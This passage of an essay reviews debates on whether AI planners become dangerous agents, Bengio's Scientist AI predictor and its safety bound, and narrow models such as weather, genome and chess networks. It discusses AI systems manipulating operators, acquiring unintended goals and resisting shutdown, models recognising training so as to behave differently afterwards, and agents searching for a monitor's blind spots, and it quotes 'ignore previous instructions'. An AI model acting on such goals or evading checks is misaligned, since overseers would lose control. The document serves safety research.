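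Yudkowsky agreed that a planner that cared only about imaginary problems was a coherent idea, and that it might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He doubted that training would reliably produce one. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans did not come to care explicitly about maximising the number of their descendants. Similarly, training on imaginary problems might produce a system that cares about more than imaginary problems. He added that a plan that would kill the planner's operators in the imaginary case might also kill them in reality, and that anyone could type in a description of the real world.

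Soares said some listeners would still see a difference between describing a plan and carrying it out. Yudkowsky accepted the difference but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous system. A careless user could add that line in a minute, which is a good reason to guard such a planner but a weaker reason to call the planner itself an agent, because somebody still has to add the line.

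Ngo then asked whether training could produce a planner that spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing microscopic machines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. When Ngo suggested that the planner might output only short, high-level plans, Yudkowsky gave the example of a one-line program that prints an instruction for Ngo to save the world. The program is perfectly safe, but Ngo still wouldn't know how to save the world. Yudkowsky argued that the danger depends on how much work goes into finding a plan, however short the plan is.

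To distinguish this danger from human-like desires, he described a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever output will actually lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind, but it would still emit instructions for killing its builders if emitting them led to more paperclips. The example shows that a system can be dangerous without feelings or conscious wishes. But the time machine selects its outputs for their actual effects, which makes it an agent in the sense that matters here. Ngo's planner selects plans for what they would achieve if someone followed them in the situation described to it, so the example does not show that the planner would be equally dangerous.

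### How hard the task has to be

Yudkowsky thought a machine might prove a very hard theorem by combining many shallow patterns, without learning to think about the world, so he did not argue that every capable system is dangerous. He found this harder to believe about science, which involves forming hypotheses about the real world and choosing experiments for what they would reveal. Analysing data that the machine had not helped collect would fall between the two.

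He compared the problem to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Such a system is possible in principle, but the first one training finds that drives red cars well will probably drive blue cars too, because the skills are the same. He expected the skills of designing powerful technology and outwitting people to overlap in this way. Ngo replied that people may overestimate the overlap because the skills occur together in humans. Evolution rewarded humans for seeking power but hardly at all for doing science, he argued, so a machine trained on science might be better at science than at seeking power.

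Ngo put the problem more sharply in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* He replaced "cure cancer" in the argument with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster through proving the Riemann hypothesis to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, but it clearly fails for chess, and he was willing to grant it for the galaxy. So it needs a further premise about where the danger starts. One commenter suggested that the danger depends on how difficult a task is and how closely it involves the real world. Ngo found this reasonable but asked why the danger should start at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times it, and nobody in the discussion had a principled answer.

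The disagreement matters because Yudkowsky had a very demanding task in mind. He expected that, at best, three months to two years would pass between the first artificial general intelligence and the point at which too many people could build a lethal one. Somebody would have to use an early system to prevent that, and his stand-in for the power required was a swarm of tiny machines that melts all the specialised chips AI runs on. Ngo hoped that weaker systems could first help with research on making AI safe. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a later reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also treats systems of intermediate ability as less worrying. It argues that people don't need to build systems whose long-term goals they would be happy to see pursued to the extreme. If Ngo is right about what weaker systems can do, planners could be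 useful well before they reach the level Yudkowsky fears.

### Soares on long tasks and wanting

By 2023, language models could do many tasks that require knowledge and reasoning, and some people asked when those who had predicted AI agents would admit they were wrong. Soares answered that the models were still bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and showed little sign of wanting anything. He claimed that these were more or less the same fact.

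He uses "want" in line with the behavioural definition of agency, so a system wants an outcome if it keeps reaching it despite obstacles. In his example, nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

A long task requires getting round obstacles and returning to the same target, because something almost always goes wrong. Suppose building a bridge takes 50 stages, and each has a 10% chance of a surprise that ruins the original plan. A builder who follows the plan blindly succeeds with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A builder who can recover from 95% of the surprises succeeds with probability 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%. Almost all of the second builder's success comes from these recoveries.

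Writing down every response in advance doesn't solve the problem. A programme of ten experiments with four possible results each has about a million possible histories, and a planner would have to work out what to learn from each one. In an earlier comment quoted in the discussion, Soares concluded that any useful plan for such a project would include an instruction to run a reasoner that studies the results as they arrive. People would then have to trust that reasoner, even if they called the original planner an oracle.

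Soares added that the system might not want what its developers trained it to want. Humans evolved desires for food, warmth and company, which in the past led to many descendants, but then they invented birth control. A machine might similarly acquire goals that only correlated with success in training. If its developers later tried to shut it down, they would be another obstacle to those goals. Soares said he offered even less argument for this claim than for the first, but the danger depends on it. A system that reliably wanted what its users asked for would be much less alarming.

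### Christiano's replies

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, replied that a system can identify which action would produce the most X without pursuing X. A user can test for this by asking it which action would produce the most Y. If it answers equally well, it was applying its skill to whatever goal the question specified. For example, a route planner that has just found the fastest way to the airport doesn't direct the next driver there unless asked.

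Soares's point about surprises seems to count against this, because nobody can ask for the whole plan at the start. Another participant answered that after each surprise, the bridge builders could describe what had gone wrong and ask for the next step. The builders and the machine together would steer towards a finished bridge, while the machine only answered questions. People could also train the machine by rating an hour's work at a time, rather than rewarding it for the final result. The participant conceded that such training might make the machine less capable.

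Some of Soares's defenders replied that a language model already wants things to some degree when someone gives it a goal and runs it in a loop. Christiano was willing to use the word that way, but in that sense, people can change what a system wants by changing the prompt. Arguments that AI will escape control depend on wants that people can't change and can't detect by testing. He objected to defining "want" so that every system that completes a long task has wants, and then assuming that a system with wants will resist its developers. I think his objection would be right even if Soares turned out to be correct about future systems, because the assumption that they will resist needs separate evidence.

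Christiano expected more powerful systems to be more likely to want things. He thought a system that earns high reward in many different contexts is particularly likely to want reward, or something that regularly goes with it. He denied that the length of the task was the cause.

### What would change their minds

Yudkowsky said he would learn something new and exciting about intelligence if problems he regards as searches for high-scoring results turned out not to be searches. He also said that people might safely design molecular machines with a successor to AlphaFold 2 if this took the same kind of thinking as predicting how proteins fold. A narrow system that designed such machines without learning to understand people would therefore count against his view.

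Ngo regarded GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as some evidence for his view, because it could do reasoning tasks without being very agentic. He said he would be significantly less optimistic if language models had needed training on tasks in complex reinforcement learning environments to learn to reason, which GPT-3 did not. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in mathematics and coding, so the evidence supports his view less clearly than it did in 2021.

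Christiano challenged Soares to name a task that AI systems could not do until they wanted things. He suspected that Soares would answer with something like going to the Moon, and would still be making the same argument after AI had made research ten times faster. One of Soares's defenders offered a test that Soares had proposed elsewhere, which was to train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it invents the indirect answers that later researchers gave. Soares did not expect the next models to pass. But because the test measures original thinking, a model could pass it without wanting anything.

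Christiano's question about X and Y suggests a better experiment. If a model kept steering towards X after its users had asked for Y, that would count against his view of it as a skill without a goal, but merely completing longer tasks would not. Another participant gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. Someone objected that even a brilliant novel would settle nothing, because the participants still had no way to measure whether the AI that wrote it was a tool.

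### Three claims that need separate evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that plans which score well can be harmful, that finding high-scoring plans requires searching over consequences, and that a system which does this search is an agent.

The hospital example shows that high-scoring plans can be harmful even without superintelligence or a machine with goals. This applies today to a language model whose users ask it for plans and follow them without checking. It doesn't apply in the same way to a weather model, which predicts rain but doesn't rank possible responses to it.

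Whether good plans require a search over consequences depends on what counts as a search. Chess programs compare possible moves by where they lead. Ngo pointed out that a poet may look only a few words ahead and still finish with a polished poem. Yudkowsky called planning only one way to succeed at search, and said that a cat's brain may contain many small habits, each adjusted by past failures to catch mice, that together work like a plan. Under this broad definition, almost any process that produces good plans is a search. A language model could also write a good plan by reusing the results of searches that people made and described. That is a plausible account of plans at or near the human level, but it explains little about how a model could find plans that no human could.

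The claim that search makes a system an agent has the least support. One commenter on Soares's argument noted that a chess program searches very well but does nothing to stop someone from flipping over the board. It searches only for moves that lead to checkmate, and none of those moves protect the game from people. This offers little reassurance about a planner that models people and computers, because such a planner has more options to consider, although knowing about an option doesn't give it a reason to take it.

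The AI systems that now complete long software tasks are more relevant to Soares's argument than chess programs are. Unlike the models he wrote about, they can keep working through a long task and get around obstacles, so in his behavioural sense they want to finish it. But completing a long task doesn't show whether they would keep pursuing it after their users asked for something else. Developers have also trained these systems with reinforcement learning and put them in scaffolds, so even if one did persist, that would not show that prediction alone had produced the goal.

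## Bengio's case for a predictor with no stake in outcomes

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, wants to build a highly capable model without training it in any way that could give it a stake in what happens. He calls the design Scientist AI. Its central part would estimate how likely statements are to be true, as a weather model estimates the chance of rain, but on any subject people can put into words.

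### From a proposal to a theorem

Bengio and colleagues described the design in February 2025, in a long paper without equations. The design combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. They suggested using it to help scientists, to check AI agents' proposed actions, and to help researchers build smarter AI more safely. The system could answer as if it did not exist or could not affect the rest of the world, as a precaution against predictions that influence events. They expected it to become safer with more computing power, because its training problem has a single correct solution and more computation should bring the model closer to it.

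According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that develops the design, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In *Introducing LawZero*, he questions whether researchers should keep imitating human intelligence, including people's capacity for deception, as machines approach human abilities. He also thought time was short. In his slides *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (October 2025), he extends the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and it reaches human level within five years.

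In work that appeared between the two main papers, Fornasiere and colleagues presented two ideas as key parts of the design: rewriting the training data to separate facts from claims, and keeping the consequences of predictions out of training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, June 2026, revised July 2026) turned these ideas into definitions and a theorem. Its predictor can estimate the effects of publishing an answer as it would those of any other event, so it no longer has to predict as if it were absent. If several forecasts would each come true once published, a separate program chooses among them by rules that people can inspect.

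### Separating claims from facts

A base language model learns what people are likely to write, which is a poor guide to the truth wherever people are often wrong. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that turning the model into a chat assistant by training it to please people also trains it to "care" about the effects of its outputs, which leads to flattery and possibly to other goals that nobody intended. The interviewer Rob Wiblin describes Bengio's alternative as replacing the question "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?"

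Bengio and colleagues would rewrite all the training text before training so that the second question can be answered. A program would turn every source into records. Direct measurements, outputs of computations and proven statements would become factual records. Everything else would be recorded as a claim made by a named source, with the place and date. Every record must be either true or false. "Hello!" is neither, so it would be recorded as "Yoshua said 'Hello!'", which is true. The record of a false claim is also true, because it states only that somebody made the claim.

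The predictor then has to estimate which claims are true. Its target is a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a starting set of beliefs once one takes the data into account. If P₀ stands for the starting beliefs and D for the records, the target probability of a statement y in a context x is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

The starting beliefs favour short explanations over long ones. The paper calls a predictor honest if it approximates Pₙ, so that its answers depend on the data and the starting beliefs, not on the effects the answers would have. An honest predictor can still be wrong, for instance when it has too little data.

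### One sentence through the pipeline

In one of the paper's examples, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s², which would explain why dropped objects seem to fall. The rewriting program would store the statement that the FAQ made this claim in 2025, rather than storing the claim itself as a fact.

During training, a second model called the Explainer proposes hidden statements that might account for the record. It must include the claim itself, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²". It could add others, such as "The people who wrote the FAQ already believed that the Earth is flat". The predictor gives each hidden statement a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities so that they explain the records better.

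As an example with invented probabilities, suppose the predictor starts by giving the claim a 10% chance, which is far too high. The society would almost certainly publish the sentence either way, say with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.90 if it is false. Seeing the sentence multiplies the odds of 1 to 9 by 0.95/0.90, which raises the probability from 10% to about 10.5%. The predictor then sees measurements of gravity, which is about 9.78 m/s² at the equator and 9.83 m/s² near the poles. A flat Earth accelerating as one piece would give the same figure everywhere. If these measurements are 10,000 times as likely when the claim is false, the claim's probability falls to about 1 in 85,000.

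A user can then ask whether the FAQ made the claim and whether the claim is true. The predictor should be nearly certain that the answer is yes to the first question and no to the second. A language model trained only to continue the FAQ would have needed only the first answer.

When a user asks a harder question, the system can use the Explainer again. The Explainer proposes several sets of relevant hidden statements, the predictor estimates the answer under each set, and the system averages the results. The user can read the hidden statements, much as a mathematician might read a proof sketch before believing a theorem.

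Finally, the scaffold determines whether to release the answer. It uses the predictor to estimate the probability p of some harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld, then compares the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), in the two cases. Releasing the verdict on the flat Earth should not change the log-odds. But if releasing the recipe for a poison would raise the chance of a mass poisoning from 0.1% to 0.2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.69, and a scaffold that allows a rise of at most 0.1 would withhold the recipe.

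This rule works only where withholding an answer is the cautious choice. Withholding might not be cautious when a nurse asks how to treat an overdose, and Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need a separate analysis. Small risks can also add up. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05, each passes the threshold, but together they could raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues must therefore also assume that the whole series of answers an honest predictor would release is safe.

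### Whether the predictor would learn what "true" means

On most subjects the records contain many claims and few direct measurements, so the predictor might learn that "X is true" means only "most people claim X". Bengio and colleagues answer that facts usually give the shortest explanation of what people write. If a drug lowers blood pressure, that one fact helps explain doctors' notes, patients' letters and textbooks in several languages. Without it, the predictor would need a separate explanation for each.

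However, a false claim that many people believe can also be a short explanation of what they wrote. For centuries medical books recommended bloodletting. The claim "bloodletting cures fevers" would explain many of those recommendations, but so would "doctors taught one another that bloodletting cures fevers", and only records of what happened to patients could show which is right. Bengio and his coauthors treat their view as an assumption that needs testing, for example with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask if something is true or if someone said it. They limit their claims to statements with a definite truth value and don't promise that the predictor would find the truth about morality.

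Nobody has finished the rewriting program. Bengio and colleagues state what it must achieve but give no algorithm. Even deciding what counts as a measurement is difficult. A published result from a drug trial is a measurement, but it is also a claim by people who wanted to publish it. If the program labels the result a fact, the predictor must treat it as true even if the researchers made it up. If the program labels it a claim, the predictor has fewer facts to learn the meaning of "true" from. Bengio and colleagues prefer to label doubtful material as claims, which makes the predictor harder to fool but relies more on their assumption about short explanations.

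### What consequence-invariant training forbids

Even with perfectly sorted data, developers could give the model a stake in outcomes through the way they train it. The 2026 paper therefore requires consequence-invariant training, in which nothing rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of what its published answers bring about. It makes no difference whether the consequences have already happened or someone merely predicts or wants them. The requirement forbids:

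- reinforcement learning that rewards answers for pleasing users, making money or having any other effect on the world;
- penalties in training for answers that would lead to harm, even though the developers mean well;
- feeding the results of a model's published answers back into the training run that produced it;
- choosing between saved versions of a model by their error after deployment.

Choosing between models by their error in actual use can reward a model for influencing the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a hospital tries out two saved versions of a model that forecasts admissions. After a month, version A's forecasts are off by 2% and version B's by 5%. Version A may be better at forecasting. But perhaps managers who saw its low forecasts scheduled too few nurses, and the hospital then had to turn patients away, which kept admissions low. In that case, choosing A for its smaller error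 would reward it for reducing care. Under the rule, developers may compare the two versions only by how well they do on the fixed data.

The predictor can still answer questions about consequences, which the scaffold needs in order to estimate harm. Developers may also record what happened after deployment and include it in the data for a later training run, which keeps the predictor up to date. The rule is harder to apply over several generations of models. A company that abandons the training methods behind its least popular models is also selecting by consequences, though more slowly. Bengio and colleagues rule out letting outcomes shape the choice of future predictors, but a company that needs to please its customers would find it difficult to comply.

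They also state the rule mathematically. If two possible futures follow from the same past and are equally likely under the starting beliefs, consequence-invariant training must treat a predictor the same as its counterpart with those futures swapped. The training therefore can't favour a predictor for bringing about one of these futures rather than the other.

In one of their examples, a counter moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. Left and right are otherwise mirror images. Let b(z) be the predictor's probability of a step to the right from position z, minus one half. If the predictor itself has the symmetry, then

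b(−z) = −b(z)

so a push to the right at −3 must go with an equal push to the left at 3. Such a predictor can't steer the counter to position 5 from everywhere, because that would take a push to the right at both places. It could still steer the counter to 0, however, since 0 is its own mirror image. The authors point out this gap themselves. They also say that it is hard to check from a model's behaviour whether its training had the symmetry, and that they haven't worked out exactly how the symmetry relates to the rule in words.

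### Why an imperfect predictor would probably be harmless

No real training run will reach the Bayesian posterior exactly, so the safety argument is about the imperfect predictors that training produces on the way and whether their errors could combine into a disaster.

Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that require either many errors or very large ones. They imagine a mental-health chatbot whose replies the predictor checks. To severely harm users who started out healthy, the chatbot would probably have to make them more vulnerable little by little, and the predictor would have to misjudge many harmful replies as safe. With 100 users and 100 critical replies to each, that would take 10,000 such errors. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only to give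 a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume independence. A single blind spot for slow manipulation could cause all 10,000 errors, so the true fraction depends on what kinds of errors neural networks tend to make.

An appendix replaces the assumption of independence with a geometric argument. It treats a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. The loss fixes the arrow's length, and the direction shows which questions the predictor gets wrong. In another invented example, there are 1,000 dimensions, only 10 of them matter for a particular harm, and the harm occurs only if those 10 account for at least half of the arrow's squared length. If the arrow points in a random direction, they account for 1% on average, and a formula in the appendix gives a chance below 1 in 10³⁵⁰ that they account for half or more.

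The chance shrinks further with more questions, so Bengio and his coauthors expect dangerous predictors to be extremely rare. They admit that this rarity could disappear if the loss hardly penalises the errors that matter for harm, because training would then leave those errors in place while correcting the others. They try to prevent this by requiring that a minimum share of the training questions be about safety.

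Training also changes a network in particular directions, so the argument must cover more than what a random network would do. Bengio and colleagues reply that consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, so it can't directly select for dangerous predictors. It could favour them only by accident, if they shared some feature that training strengthens for other reasons.

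### The bound and what it depends on

The theorem puts these two claims together:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail, the scaffold's harm check, would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a limit the designers set in advance. If randomly initialised predictors were sorted into narrow bands by their loss before any training, R would be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band. C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the fraction of dangerous predictors within a band.

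The proof is short. At any stage of training, the predictor is in some band, and whichever band it is in, the chance that it is dangerous is at most C × R. The overall chance is an average over the bands, and an average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so the overall chance is also at most C × R.

Nobody knows the real values of C and R, so the following numbers are invented. If R is one in a trillion and C is a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C is a trillion instead, the bound is 1, which gives no information because every probability is at most 1. The theorem requires only that C be finite, and the authors argue informally that it should be small.

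Sorting by loss makes their argument more plausible. Accurate predictors are extremely rare among random networks, and training makes them common, so training can multiply the frequency of a rare property by an enormous factor. C leaves out this improvement in accuracy because it compares trained predictors only with random ones that have the same loss. But almost no random network has a loss as low as a trained one, so researchers can't estimate R in the bands that matter just by creating random networks and testing them.

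Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. They suggest that researchers search narrow bands for dangerous predictors, perhaps with methods physicists use to sample rare states. If the search found many, R could not be small, but if it found none, R might still be large because the search could have missed them.

LawZero announced the paper in a press release titled *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), but the theorem supports a weaker claim. It shows that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if such predictors are rare enough to begin with and training doesn't favour them too much. Nearly all of the dispute is about whether those two conditions hold, and the mathematics doesn't establish either.

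The paper also gives a simpler argument that doesn't need the condition on C. With enough computation the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior's answers are safe with the guardrail in place, the predictor's answers will eventually be safe too. But developers can't use this argument to work out how much computation is enough, or whether the model they have today is safe.

### What the argument leaves out

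The theorem covers only dangers that arise inside a single predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse, such as using an honest predictor to plan an attack, and agents built on top of the predictor. They don't know whether the safety properties hold when several predictors interact, and they leave designers to decide which events count as harmful.

The argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. This exclusion is larger than it may seem, because the theorem measures danger by the posterior's probabilities, not by what would really happen. Suppose a new pesticide kills bees but nothing in the data suggests it. A perfectly honest predictor would rate advice to spray it as safe, and this would not make the predictor dangerous under the theorem's definition, even though the spraying would kill bees.

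Bengio and his coauthors assume that nobody has chosen the data in order to steer the predictor, and they don't claim to stop attackers who hide instructions in its input. The rewriting should help somewhat against such attacks. If a web page contained "ignore previous instructions", the predictor would receive a record that someone wrote those words, which is not a reason to obey them.

The problem of eliciting latent knowledge also remains partly unsolved, because a model might represent something internally that its answers don't reveal. The Explainer should make this less likely, because it has to put its hidden statements into ordinary language and training checks whether they improve the predictions. But Bengio and colleagues accept that some of what the model represents may never be put into words, and that an inner optimiser could in principle go undetected there.

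### Criticism, and the step from predictor to agent

The LessWrong post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* criticised the earlier version of the design. It argues that Bengio has not considered what would follow if the design succeeded, and predicts that the design would run into the same alignment failures as AI agents. It also argues that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and questions on philosophical grounds whether an AI could predict the world without modelling itself. The 2026 design largely removes this last difficulty, because the predictor has to estimate the effects of its own published answers.

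The objection about success is harder to answer, because a very good predictor would be useful to anyone who wanted to build an agent. Bengio and colleagues argue that their design need not lose any of a language model's abilities. A user could give the predictor the opening of any text and ask how likely it is to be true that a given word comes next. If that works, someone with unrestricted access could also make the predictor imitate a person and use a scaffold to turn it into an agent, as with any language model. The rewriting separates imitation from truth but does not remove the ability to imitate.

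In an interview with Wiblin in May 2026, Bengio claimed that developers could turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. In the paper that followed in June, Bengio and colleagues don't prove this. They propose leaving the predictor as it is and putting any agency into the scaffold, where people can inspect the rules. For example, the scaffold could take suggestions for repairing a server from an untrusted AI agent, use the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to cause harm, and carry out only those with a low enough risk. They see such checks as a way to make agents safer, but leave the design of a full agent to later work.

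However, an agent can supply the coordination that the theorem treats as unlikely. Suppose the predictor misjudges only 1 in 10,000 harmful suggestions, at random. An agent that submits 10,000 different harmful suggestions has about a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. This can happen even if the predictor has no hidden goal and its errors are unrelated, because the agent searches for them. A scaffold could limit the number of attempts or shut off an agent after its first harmful suggestion. How well these measures work depends on the agent and the scaffold as much as on the predictor, so a guarantee about the predictor doesn't cover the whole system. Critics also doubt that the design would be technically sound in practice, and some fear that it will arrive too late to matter.

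### What LawZero has tested

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. As of late November 2026, the only experimental study listed on LawZero's *Research* page tested existing language models rather than a Scientist AI predictor. The page omits the June paper, so it may also omit other experiments LawZero has published.

For the study, researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models, with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, at one sentence of a text by either switching off some of the activations or adding random noise. They then asked the model questions such as which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could easily detect and locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy. The models could also learn from examples in the prompt to distinguish the two kinds of interference.

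Developers have used dropout, the switching-off method, during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use traces of it to recognise that it is being trained. If so, it might behave well in training and differently afterwards, which would matter for the safety of any model, including a predictor. But the study doesn't show whether rewritten data would make a model more honest, or how often training produces dangerous predictors.

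Bengio and colleagues suggest a more direct experiment, in which researchers take an existing language model, train it further on rewritten data with the new objective, and see whether it reasons more accurately and behaves more safely than ordinary models. They don't want the real predictor to start from an existing model, but this experiment would test the separation of claims from facts at a fraction of the cost of building the whole system. It would reveal much less about C and R, because the model would begin with whatever habits it had picked up from imitating people.

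## Whether a narrow model stays safe as it improves

Bengio's predictor would answer questions on any subject, so its safety has to come from how developers train it. Weather models have a simpler safeguard because they learn from records of air, water and land, which contain nothing about operators a model could deceive or a power supply it could protect. But a model can be narrow in what it outputs, what its data cover or what its training rewards, and still be broad in the other two.

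### Narrow outputs, narrow data and narrow rewards

Narrow outputs limit what a system can do by itself. For example, a program that can only display a percentage can't send an email. But narrow outputs do less to limit what people do in response. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one plan from about a million (2²⁰), so a model with wide knowledge could guide a user through a harmful project with such answers alone.

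Narrow data limit what a model can take into account. Omohundro's chess robot could foresee someone switching it off, but a network given only chess positions couldn't have learned that it can be switched off. Narrow data don't make a model safe if the subject itself is dangerous, as viral genomes are.

Narrow rewards limit which habits training strengthens. Training on a fixed archive, for instance, gives no reward for influencing events. But a narrow reward doesn't erase what a model already knows, which matters when a company trains a general chatbot a little further for one job.

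| System | Outputs | Data | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI weather model | Narrow: temperature, wind and so on | Narrow: past weather | Narrow: fit to the data |
| Genome model | Narrow: DNA letters | Narrow: genomes | Narrow: fit to the data |
| Chess evaluator | Narrow: a chance of winning | Narrow: chess positions | Narrow: fit to an engine's evaluations |
| Chess program that learns by playing itself | Narrow: moves | Narrow: its own games | Narrow, but for results: winning |
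| Chatbot with extra training on code | Broad: any text | Broad: most of what people write about | Narrow in the last stage only |

### Weather, proteins and genomes

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, runs an AI model called AIFS alongside its older physics-based one. According to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), AIFS became fully operational in February 2025. Models of this type learn mostly from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and from the physics-based system's analyses of current conditions. They also need similar data to start each new forecast.

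ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* puts AIFS ahead of the physics-based model on most variables, with errors 5 to 15% lower in the medium range. A second version, in use since July 2025, produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. ECMWF reports gains of up to 20% from this version on some measures, though its grid cells are about 31 km across, compared with 9 km for the physics-based system. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded AIFS again and added its first data-driven forecasts of waves and snow cover. The 2025 update substantially improved rain forecasts by adding physical constraints, so model size doesn't explain all of this progress.

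AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence of amino acids. DeepMind trained it mainly on structures that laboratories had measured. In a blind contest in 2020, its typical error for the protein's backbone was about the width of an atom. Here too the gain came largely from better design, since the network has fewer than 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), far fewer than a modern language model. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 extended the predictions to proteins bound to DNA or drug-like molecules.

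Genome models come in two forms. AlphaGenome, also from Google DeepMind, reads a stretch of DNA and predicts what a laboratory would measure there, such as how active a gene is. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026) reports that the model takes in a million DNA letters and makes predictions as fine as a single letter. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *ゲノミクス:AlphaGenomeはDNA変異の影響を予測する* (2026), the developers trained the model on human and mouse genomes, and it predicts 5,930 signals for humans or 1,128 for mice. AlphaGenome matched or beat the best existing models on 25 of 26 tests of predicting a mutation's effects.

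Evo 2, which the Arc Institute developed with NVIDIA and others, predicts the DNA itself, one letter after another, much as a language model predicts text. It is the clearest case of growth by scale. According to NVIDIA, the training data grew from 300 billion DNA letters for its predecessor, Evo, to about 9 trillion for Evo 2. The largest model grew from 7 billion parameters to 40 billion, and the longest input from about 131,000 letters to about a million. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model generates whole-genome sequences that are more natural and coherent than those of earlier methods.

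Nobody appears to have reported goal-directed behaviour in any of these models, but their developers mostly test accuracy and had little reason to look for anything else. Brixi and colleagues looked inside Evo 2 and found representations of biological features, such as the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. Such a search can miss things that nobody thought to look for. The stronger reason for confidence is that a goal of staying in operation would need some representation of computers and people, which nothing in the training would have made useful.

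### A chess predictor that plays to win

A predictor can become an agent of a sort even when its outputs, data and rewards are narrow. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million online chess games. They had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches through possible continuations, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. At 50 milliseconds per move, the 15.3 billion estimates took the equivalent of about 24 years on one machine. The researchers then trained networks to predict the estimate for a given position and move. The networks never played a game during training and were not rewarded for winning.

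To make a network play, the researchers added a rule that picks the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning. If the network predicts 62% for a knight move, 55% for a pawn move and 31% for a queen move, the program moves the knight. It doesn't search ahead. The largest network still reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was much lower, perhaps partly because people tend to resign in lost positions and programs play on. Larger networks played better:

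| Player | Rating against programs | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 2054 | 88.9% |
| 136 million parameters | 2156 | 94.5% |
| 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, the source of the estimates | 2713 | 99.8% |

Memorisation can't explain these results, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. The program steers towards checkmate even from new positions, so it is an agent within chess by the behavioural definition.

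Its goal, however, comes from the rule that picks the move. If a programmer replaced "highest" with "lowest", the same network would play to lose, so it passes Christiano's test of whether a system can apply its skill to Y as readily as to X. Ruoss and colleagues also built a variant that picks the lowest value, but that variant still plays to win, because its network predicts how good a position is for the opponent, who moves next.

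The program also fails in a way that a player with a lasting goal would not. The network sorts chances of winning into 128 bands, and in an overwhelming position several moves fall into the top band. In one game the smallest network could have forced mate in three moves but chose a check that led to mate in five. On its next turn it might switch to another winning plan, because it has no record of what it was doing. As a result, games it should win can end in draws. The fix was to let Stockfish choose the move whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%.

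The networks became better at chess as they grew from 9 million to 270 million parameters, but the program still scored only legal moves. Scoring those moves more accurately doesn't add other options, such as shutting down the opponent's computer.

Ruoss and colleagues argue that training on a chess engine's estimates is unlikely to produce a player much stronger than the engine, which limits how suddenly new abilities could appear. Training on the results of games has no such limit. In their tournament, a network from Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by playing itself and being rewarded for wins, was rated 2418 without search, while their largest network was rated 2299. But the limit applies only when another machine supplies the answers. AIFS now beats the physics-based model that helps prepare its training data, because those data also contain measurements of the actual weather.

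Later researchers have added search back to such predictors. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) trained a model on 54.3 billion chess estimates and data from other board games such as Hex, and added a procedure that explores sequences of moves before choosing a move. The search covers several games but still considers only moves on a board.

### When the subject includes people

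The chess network didn't have to model people because Stockfish supplied the answers. Other researchers built Maia, a network that learned from 12 million games to predict which moves people of different skill levels would make. To do that well, a network has to learn which threats a beginner overlooks, so it is partly modeling human error even though the game is the same.

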